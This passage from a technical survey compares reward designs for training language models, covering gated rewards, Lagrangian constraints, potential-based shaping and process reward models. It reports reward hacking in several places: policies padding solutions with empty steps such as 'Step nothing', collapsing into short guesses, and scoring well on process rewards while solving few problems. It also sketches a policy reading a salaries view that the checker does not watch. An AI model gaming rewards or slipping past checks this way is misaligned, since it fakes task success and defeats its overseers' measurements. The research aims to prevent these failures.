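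*H²R* (2026) tested a gate on a different secondary reward, one for good intermediate steps in mathematics. Accuracy was 45.7% when only correct answers could earn this reward, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a single gated score, and it also recommends gating. One of the GDPO runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so engineering problems may partly explain the failures.

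The designer still has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. Correctness was the primary reward in all their settings, but they acknowledge that a reward that moves the policy only slightly is not necessarily trustworthy.

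Like the gate on the whole reward, this gate provides little training signal early on, because the secondary reward is zero while every response fails the primary rule. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Decomposer*, where they trained a model to turn recorded note data into programs in Strudel, a music programming language. They rewarded faithfulness to the notes and readable code, normalised the two rewards separately with GDPO, and replaced both with a penalty if the program did not compile. Untrained models rarely wrote a valid program, so they started with SFT on synthetic examples. Without SFT, the policy learned to write short lists of notes that compiled but captured almost none of the music.

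The opposite problem appears on easy prompts. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of eight correct answers, one of which has a slightly lower length score than the rest. Their primary scores are equal, so only length separates them. Before the batch-level step, GDPO gives the answer with the lower length score an advantage of −2.47, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. In a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones of ideal length, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. A correct answer that is a few words too long can therefore be penalized more than a wrong answer.

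Leng and colleagues measured the effect on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with gated length rewards throughout. Dropping all the gated rewards raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. CONCUR keeps these rewards but adjusts their normalised scores so that a response with a higher primary score never gets a lower secondary one, and responses with a perfect primary score all get the same secondary score.

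| Average over 15 benchmarks | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on only one of the three models, so its advantage in NVIDIA's experiments does not hold for every mixture of tasks. CONCUR made gains but lost brevity in mathematics, where it no longer favours the shorter of two correct answers.

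## Rules as constraints with a threshold

With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable rate of rule violations, and training searches for the weight on the rule that achieves it. A designer who sets the weight directly can't tell from it how often the trained policy will break the rule.

### One cycle of the multiplier

Each rule k has a cost, and the average cost J_k over the policy's responses must stay within a limit d_k. The problem is to

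maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(policy || reference), subject to J_k ≤ d_k for every k

The simplest cost is 1 if a response breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. J_k is then the violation rate, and the 1% limit in the database example means d_k is 0.01.

The Lagrangian method moves the constraints into the objective and gives each one a multiplier λ_k, which is never negative:

L = E[r] − β·KL − Σ λ_k·(J_k − d_k)

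Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. L falls when λ_k grows if the rule is over its limit, and when λ_k shrinks if the rule is under it. With a step size η, the multiplier update is

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η·(J_k − d_k))

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and η is 2. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 1,000 queries, and the checker finds that 60 of them read a forbidden table. The rate is 6%, five percentage points over the limit.
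2. Each of those 60 queries loses 0.5 from its task reward, so a right result from a forbidden table scores 0.5.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy with these scores.
4. The multiplier rises by 2 × 0.05, from 0.5 to 0.6, and violations cost more in the next cycle.

Once the rate has fallen to 0.5%, the multiplier drops by 2 × 0.005, or 0.01, per cycle. It falls slowly because the rate can be at most one percentage point below a 1% limit but many points above it. A burst of violations early in training may therefore keep the penalty high for a long time.

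If the process settles, either the policy meets the limit without any penalty and λ is zero, or the violation rate equals the limit. The second case is common when breaking the rule helps with the task, because the best policy then breaks it as often as the limit allows.

### How large the penalty must be

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the size of the penalty. Suppose that the reference model reads a forbidden table in 20% of its queries, and that doing so neither helps nor hurts the task reward. The odds of a violation are 1 to 4, and a penalty of λ multiplies them by exp(−λ/β). A rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so

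(1/4)·exp(−λ/β) = 1/99

exp(λ/β) = 99/4 = 24.75

λ = β·ln 24.75 ≈ 3.2β

With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.32 is enough. If violations also earn an extra task reward of Δ, the penalty must cancel that too, so λ becomes Δ + 3.2β. A designer would have to know the base rate, Δ and β to choose the right fixed weight, whereas the multiplier update requires only the measured violation rate.

Each tenfold tightening of the limit adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to the multiple of β. A limit of 0.1% needs 5.5β and a limit of 0.01% needs 7.8β, but no finite penalty brings the rate to zero. As λ grows without bound, and with no other reward, the optimum approaches

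reference(y|x) / P(reference complies) if y complies, and 0 otherwise

Enforcing a hard rule, one that every output must meet, amounts to conditioning the reference model on compliance. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) derive this result in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The KL divergence from the reference model is then −ln p, where p is the probability that an output of the reference model complies. The divergence is 0.22 if 80% of those outputs comply, but 13.8 if one in a million does.

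Training a network to reach that optimum is harder than writing it down. A policy can comply fully just by repeating one compliant sentence, and something close to this happened when Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would call very positive. Trained on the reward alone, the model wrote phrases such as "performance performance performance". With Ziegler and colleagues' KL penalty, a single sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples. The optimum for that objective keeps the reference model's variety among compliant texts, so training had failed to reach it. Khalifa and colleagues' own method, which fits the network to the reweighted distribution, kept the texts varied, but average compliance across 17 such rules was still below 100% when training stopped.

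### Requiring a share of outputs

Some rules apply only to a collection of responses. For instance, a model that writes biographies might have to write half of them about women. Rewarding each biography of a woman would achieve this only if the reward happened to be the right size.

Khalifa and colleagues call this a distributional constraint. They look for the distribution closest to the reference model, in KL divergence, that has the required averages. The solution has the same exponential form as before:

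reference(x)·exp(Σ λᵢ·φᵢ(x))/Z

Here φᵢ(x) is 1 if text x has property i, and λᵢ can be positive or negative. Their GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Raising that to 50% multiplies the odds by 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. The team found the λ values before policy training by reweighting a large sample of the model's texts until the weighted share matched the target. They then trained a network to approximate the resulting distribution.

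| Subject of biography | Required share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The first row comes from one run and the other four from another. Every share moved towards its target, but the shares of properties that had to become much more common fell well short. Since the exact solution meets the targets, most of the shortfall probably arose in the second stage, when the network had to learn to produce texts that the reference model rarely generates.

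### Safe RLHF

Researchers adopted constraints in chatbot training to handle the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combines both in one reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or harmful. The annotators agreed with each other more often on the separate rankings (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness) than on one overall preference (61.7%).

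Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The safety labels fix the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below it. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero, but standard reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that. They limited the average cost instead, adjusting a multiplier according to a moving average of the cost.

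Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds, with an average-cost limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Each round added new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that had successfully attacked the model, so these improvements can't be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier alone.

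A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the adaptive multiplier. The team subtracted the cost from the reward using seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or below, and those of 5 or above, sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, which a limit on the violation rate does not. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and +5, whose average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model already met the average limit while nearly half of its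 responses were unsafe, and training with that limit did not make it safer.

To fix this, they replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that an extremely safe response counts as 0 rather than −10. The average in the example becomes 2.5, which violates the constraint. With this change, the number of unsafe responses did fall during training. But an average of non-negative costs cannot fall below zero, so the standard update can only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged, and the policy has no slack in the constraint to trade for helpfulness.

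### Holding a reward at its useful level

Constraints can also limit how high a proxy reward goes. Beyond some level, a higher proxy reward often goes with lower real quality, which is called over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls that level the proxy point and uses it as the threshold.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used a group of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality. They first trained on each reward alone to find the reward level at which quality began to fall. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the levels found separately, and thresholds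 set at that pair worked better.

The most successful version made closeness to the original model the objective and required each reward to equal its threshold. The multiplier on an equality constraint can become negative, which turns a reward above its threshold into a penalty and pushes it back down. A version that only required each reward to reach its threshold let one reward drift above it and finished slightly lower on quality. Both versions beat fixed weights. The team used ten runs to tune those weights and ten to find the thresholds.

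The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. Finding the thresholds also requires some access to true quality. The convergence theory covers the average of the policies over training, not the last policy. A run could therefore alternate between violation rates of 0% and 2%, average 1%, and stop at 2%.

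Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that a ceiling on the reward keeps the policy needlessly close to its starting point. In their tests, a reward model predicted preferences with 75.9% accuracy for responses made of tokens that its training data supported, and 58.1% for other responses. High scores are therefore less reliable for the second group, but a ceiling on the average reward does not distinguish between the two.

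### Multipliers in GRPO

Most of this work used PPO. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel a multiplier, just as it cancels a fixed weight. Suppose all four queries in a group return the right result, but one reads a forbidden table. If the training code subtracts the penalty before normalising, that query has an advantage of −1.73 whether the multiplier λ is 2 or 0.01.

The reverse can happen when λ is very high and the constraint should dominate. If all four queries comply, they differ only in task reward, and normalisation restores that reward to full strength however small its weight.

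Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out the general case. When the rewards and costs are summed before normalising, the effective weight on component j is

λ_j·σ_j/σ_S

where σ_j is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Every multiplier affects σ_S, so raising the multiplier for one rule also changes the influence of the reward and of the other rules. Each group has its own σ_S as well, which changes how much the groups count relative to each other.

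Their method, Constrained GRPO, normalises each component first and applies the multipliers afterwards:

A = λ_R·Z_R − Σ λ_k·Z_k

Z_R and Z_k are the normalised reward and costs, and λ_R is the weight on the reward. In the example, the violating query now has an advantage of −1.73·λ, so a small multiplier has a small effect. MO-GRPO and GDPO also normalise each term separately, but they use fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues also make all the weights sum to 1, so strengthening one rule still weakens the rest, though by a known amount. They acknowledge that the update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian.

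The two methods behaved differently in a small simulated world, where an agent had to cross a grid without letting its battery run low. Lava covered 20% of the squares, and both violation rates had a limit of 1%. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, and results were stable across five runs. When the terms were summed before normalisation, both rates fell almost to zero early in training although the multipliers were small, and learning was less stable. With fixed weights, a lava penalty of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits. The agent earned a reward only at the goal, so attempts within many groups probably differed only in their violations, as in the example with four queries.

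*SafeDojo* (2026) has since applied the same combination of multipliers and separate normalisation to a robot policy, and *AP-GRPO* (2026) has applied it to reconstructing speech from people with speech disorders.

### Hard gates and soft limits on the road

Girgis and colleagues then tested the method on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned the next four seconds of a car's path. The benchmark's overall score multiplies several pass-or-fail safety checks by an average of progress, comfort and similar qualities, so one failed check reduces a scene's score to zero, as a gate does.

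The team used this score directly as a reward in one run. In the constrained runs, the average of progress and the other qualities was the reward, and each of three safety checks had to succeed 99% of the time. The results for ordinary driving scenes were:

| Training | Overall score | Stays on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 |
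| GRPO, hard gate | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 |

The gated run scored below the SFT model on the measure it was trained on. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which removes the learning signal whenever any check fails. A soft limit still distinguishes a path that fails one check from one that fails three. But the comparison included only two sets of fixed weights, so a more thorough search might have narrowed that gap.

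Constrained GRPO improved safety but made less progress along the route than the SFT model or any other GRPO run. Slower progress is consistent with the constraints if the policy has to drive more slowly to stay on the road, but it also missed its 99% targets on the test scenes, most clearly for the drivable area.

The training curves fit the earlier analysis. When the terms were summed before normalisation, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero, yet progress kept increasing and compliance with the drivable-area rule stayed below its target. When the terms were normalised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions later became more frequent, their multiplier rose and the drivable-area multiplier fell.

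Constrained GRPO is not clearly better than PPO with multipliers. On harder scenes that began with the car out of position, PPO scored 0.536 and Constrained GRPO 0.516, against 0.444 for SFT and 0.381 for the gate. PPO also avoided more collisions in both kinds of scene. Its disadvantage is that it has to train a second network.

### Making length the reward and correctness the constraint

A constraint can also reverse the usual roles of length and correctness. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and constrained correctness, format and the use of whole numbers. The required rate of correct answers was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the size of the model. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens:

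| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.629 (297) | 0.770 (330) | 0.768 (127) |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.604 (347) | 0.642 (753) | 0.891 (328) |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 0.640 (247) | 0.751 (335) | 0.731 (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.712 (293) | 0.802 (350) | 0.887 (257) |

The difference from GDPO is largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the constrained policy's answers were also twice as long there, so the two methods traded off brevity and correctness differently. The smallest model gives a fairer comparison because the average lengths are almost equal. At that size, the constrained policy answered 8 percentage points more of the problems correctly.

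All three models met their thresholds on the training problems but missed them on the test problems. On the test problems, the largest model reached 88.7% against a threshold of 95%, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 80.2% against a threshold of 90%. A designer who needs a certain rate in deployment should measure it on prompts not used in training, and may have to train with a stricter threshold.

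Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, start from a similar problem, which is to minimise the length allowed for each question while keeping the success rate above a threshold. They found a gradually changing multiplier impractical because it needs carefully tuned step sizes and a long training run. Their method, PALU, replaces it with a switch:

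- If the policy answered the question correctly at least 80% of the time in the previous pass through the data, the length limit for that question shrinks.
- Otherwise, the limit returns to its maximum of 16,000 tokens.

The size of each cut depends on how much the lengths of correct answers vary. If the longest correct answer has 6,000 tokens and the median has 4,000, the limit falls by 2,000. Questions whose correct answers all have similar lengths get small cuts.

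On five mathematics benchmarks, PALU shortened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 65% on average and raised accuracy by 15%. The accuracy gain is measured against the model before training, so ordinary GRPO training on 12,000 problems may account for much of it. PALU applies its threshold to each question separately, so easy questions cannot compensate for hard ones. A single multiplier does not prevent this, and Li and colleagues' policy collapsed despite being trained with one.

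### What a threshold leaves open

Even an exact violation rate is an average over the training prompts. Suppose that 10% of the support staff's questions concern pay, and that the reference model reads the salaries table for 20% of those questions and never for others. The overall violation rate is then 2%. A penalty of only 0.8β is enough to meet a limit of 1%, but the policy still reads the table for one pay question in ten. If half of the questions in actual use concern pay, the violation rate will be 5%. A separate constraint for pay questions would help, but only if the designer knows in advance which prompts are risky.

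*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the simple average. One requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. A confidence guarantee still depends on the prompts in use resembling those in the data.

Strict limits are also hard to measure. With a true violation rate of 1%, a batch of 128 responses contains no violations about 28% of the time. The multiplier then falls as if the rule were being met. A moving average, like the one in Safe RLHF, reduces this noise but reacts more slowly. For a limit of one in a million, ordinary training batches would almost never contain a violation to learn from.

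A limit can also be impossible to meet. Its multiplier then keeps rising, and if the weights sum to 1, the reward and the other rules lose nearly all their influence. Girgis and colleagues warn that this can stop learning, and they know of no reliable way to choose feasible limits in advance. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them during training.

The multiplier responds only to violations that the checker or cost model detects. Suppose the company's database also has a view, a saved query that staff can read like a table, which shows salaries under another name. The checker looks only for the salaries table, so it doesn't penalize a query that reads the view. As the multiplier rises, training pushes the policy more strongly toward answering pay questions through the view, and the measured violation rate can fall to 1% while the policy still reveals the same salaries.

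## Partial credit and step-by-step rewards

A policy can't learn much from a rule it almost never satisfies. At a 1% success rate, only 7.7% of GRPO groups of eight responses contain a success, compared with 57% at a 10% success rate. A policy with a 1% success rate would need 84 responses per prompt to reach 57%.

Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so the policy can learn even while it rarely completes the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently. Only 1% of responses get both right, but 57% of groups of eight contain a response with the first step right. Rewarding that step would let training compare better and worse responses in all of those groups, except the rare ones in which every response gets it right.

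Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much shaping rewards helped or harmed agents in small grid worlds. The agents were small networks, and a language model wrote the rewards as code. In one world, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs. In a smaller version of the same world, the agent succeeded 99.8% of the time without shaping, and unrevised shaping lowered the average to 85.3%. In a world with lava, unrevised shaping lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task.

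Partial credit for language models has similar problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a mathematics problem whose answer is 117. The right answer earns 1, and 118 earns 0.6 because a model that does the calculus correctly but overlooks an overlap at the origin gets 118. For any other answer, a grader scores the working. Policies often repeat early steps that are known to earn credit, so a response that keeps repeating itself loses 0.3 unless its final answer is right. But the 0.6 depends only on the final answer, so a guess of 118 with no working earns it too.

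### Shaping that keeps the best policy the best

Researchers met this problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. An agent that moves back and forth for long enough therefore earns more than one that reaches the goal.

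The obvious remedy is to take the 3 points back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With this extra reward, every policy that was optimal for the original task remains optimal, and no other policy becomes optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

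Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end. Take three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. For N steps, what remains is

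shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot change Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every possible total reward from that start, so the ranking of policies and the differences between their totals stay the same.

The potential of the final state matters because episodes can end in different states. In Grześ's counterexample, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. Dropping only the last shaping reward isn't enough, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. The potential has to be zero wherever the episode stops, including at a time limit.

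The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the task, and if there is no discounting, every episode must eventually end. Language model episodes do end, because responses have a maximum length. The potential does not have to be accurate. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential for simulated robots from a small model's comparisons of pairs of images. A mistaken comparison may slow learning, but it does not change the optimal policy. The potential can even change during training. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the final step into the goal is still rewarded after the potential drops to zero.

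### Why GRPO cancels it

Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, as Yang and colleagues note. Suppose a designer sets the potential to 0 at the prompt, 0.3 once the database model has chosen the right tables, and 0.6 once it has also joined them correctly. A query that gets this far receives shaping rewards of +0.3, +0.3, and then −0.6 when it ends and the potential returns to zero, so the shaping rewards sum to zero.

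In general, the total reward for a response y to a prompt x is r(x,y) − Φ(x). All the responses in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so they all lose the same Φ(x). Subtracting the group's mean removes it, which leaves the advantages the same as they would be without shaping. Eight failed queries still have equal totals, even if one was nearly right. Potential-based shaping, which has the best guarantee, therefore doesn't help with rare successes when each response has a single total.

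Partial credit that changes these advantages must also change how some responses rank against others. This can be fairly harmless. If a program's reward is the share of tests it passes, one that passes them all still ranks highest, and only the order of the failures changes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove more generally that some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies without having the potential form. But if the policy never finds a complete success, it may settle on the kind of failure that earns the most reward.

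Potential-based shaping can matter when the algorithm assigns credit to separate steps. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, while some variants credit a step with the rewards from that point on. With shaping, those rewards add up to r − Φ(s) for a step taken in state s. Φ(s) is the same whichever step the policy takes from s, so subtracting it doesn't favour any step on average. It can make the updates less noisy if Φ(s) is close to the policy's expected reward from s.

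PPO can use partial credit more directly because its second network predicts future reward. Before that network has learned anything, the +0.3 for choosing the right tables can reinforce the choice even if the query later fails. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that store an estimate of future reward for each action. For these learners, shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential. It gives the learner a head start, and its influence fades as the estimates improve.

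GRPO also gets some information about steps from its groups. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that when several responses share an opening, GRPO in effect scores that opening by their average reward. Correcting for how often each step occurs in the group let models reach their best performance in half as many training steps. If every response in a group fails, all these averages are zero too.

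### A process reward model that paid for empty steps

To write a potential by hand, someone has to define progress. A process reward model instead learns to judge progress by scoring each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model helps when a program can already check the final answer.

The training labels came from an automatic test. For each step of a sampled solution, a 7-billion-parameter model tried eight times to finish the solution from there, and the step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An irrelevant remark passes this test easily because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem afterwards.

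The team then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. Each response earned

α·(sum of the step scores) + (reward for a correct answer)

Training with a reward for correctness alone raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When step scores were added to the reward, accuracy after one pass through the data was 11.2%, less than half what it was before training.

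The policy had learned to write more steps. One response began with reasonable but vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps of a single word or emoji. "Step nothing" scored 0.13, and the response scored 146 points in total. In the team's main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points and the step scores had a weight of 1, so six vague steps at 0.98 or 39 copies of "Step nothing" would earn more than solving the problem.

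Some simple defences failed. When Gao and colleagues added meaningless or repeated steps to a correct solution, the padded version could still get a higher total score despite a fixed penalty per step. Averaging the step scores removed the reward for having more steps, but it favoured solutions that repeated their last sentence many times. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse.

### Clip and Delta

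Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and "Step nothing" gets −0.37. Extra steps can no longer raise the total.

Delta pays the difference between each step's score and the next one's. Let p_k be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. The reward for step k is

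- p_k − p_(k+1) if k is below K − 1
- p_k if k is K − 1
- 0 for the last step, which the correctness reward covers.

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 become rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the total would be the same however many steps came between the first and the last. The rewards from the second step on add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score and the final result, but not with the scores of later steps.

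The table shows accuracy on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws each token at random from its predicted probability distribution.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus a model that predicts correctness | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
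| Plus normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but the process reward model then added little. The greedy gain of 0.9 points over correctness alone is not much larger than the sampling error of about 0.65 points on a test of 5,000 problems. On five other Qwen models, using both repairs changed greedy accuracy by −0.4 to +0.7 points relative to correctness alone. Sampled accuracy rose more consistently, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

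The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply to Delta, although both sums telescope. With the step score as the potential, potential-based shaping uses the current score minus the previous one, whereas Delta uses the current score minus the next. Delta's sum therefore reduces to the first step's score, which the policy can influence, while the shaping sum leaves only the potential of the prompt.

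Delta also relies on how PPO assigns credit. Delta subtracts each step's score from the reward of the step before it, and PPO ignores earlier rewards when assigning credit to a step. Each step is therefore credited with its own score but not with the matching subtraction. Under GRPO with one total reward per response, Delta would reward only a promising first step.

### Process rewards since then

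DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any process reward, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls its success with outcome rewards alone surprising, given how long the model's chains of reasoning are. Other researchers kept trying to fix process rewards. Yang and colleagues describe a method that values a step by the lowest of the later scores instead of their sum. Adding a step can then never raise the value, so the model has no incentive to pad its reasoning with extra steps.

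Process rewards can give a model a reason to say as little as possible. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems with process rewards and no correctness reward. The policies reached reward scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The team attributes about 43% of the gain in reward to style. When the reward was the lowest step score from a Qwen process reward model, the policy learned to write minimal text that contained no errors because it contained almost nothing. When the reward was the last step's score from Skywork, another process reward model, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning.

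This is a severe test, since AIME problems are very hard for a model of that size and the reward never checked the answer. But the process reward models also failed a simpler check that involved no training. When the team paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Qwen model's scores mostly stayed high. Skywork gave lower scores to the mismatched pairs, but it penalized false assumptions inserted into the reasoning less than Qwen did.

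The most favourable recent result comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a process reward model without any labels, using the probabilities a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Policies exploited it less often and less severely than a process reward model trained on human labels. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with it gave 4% higher accuracy than training with a reward for correct answers. Exploitation still occurred in some runs, so a designer would have to watch real accuracy during training and be ready to stop.

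### Bonuses for format, length, tool use and effort

Many designers add simpler bonuses, with neither a potential nor a cap to protect them. Each one pays for something a program can count, and there is usually a cheap way to produce it:

| Bonus | What the program counts | Cheap way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The required tags | Tags with little or nothing between them |
| Brevity | Tokens | A short guess |
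| Tool use | Calls to a tool | Calls whose results the answer ignores |
| Effort | Long reasoning, or words such as "check" | Repetition and stock phrases |

A format bonus can dominate training even when correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of Korean self-correction, gives +2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, then adds 1 if the reasoning is inside the right tags and subtracts 1 if it isn't. A correct answer without the tags scores 1, and a wrong answer with them scores −1. But on problems that the model never solves, the responses' scores differ only because of the tags, and GRPO reinforces tag use at full strength, as it does with SRPO's small format reward.

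Brevity bonuses have caused the clearest measured harm. When Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers, the model collapsed into nine-token guesses. Adding a gate largely prevented this.

Yang and colleagues list several other ways to control length. One gives no reward to a response above a token limit and tightens the limit in stages. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. A third applies a penalty that grows with the overrun.

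They also point out that a discount factor below 1 would favour short responses without any bonus, and that hardly anyone has tried this. With γ at 0.999 per token, a correct answer of 200 tokens would be worth about 0.82 at its start and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37. A wrong answer that scores 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so a short guess gains nothing. But a problem that needs 1,000 tokens also counts for less.

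GRPO can favour certain lengths even if the reward doesn't depend on length. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives, the algorithm divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, training pushes down each token of the short answer ten times as hard. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, wrong answers may grow longer without the model reasoning more carefully.

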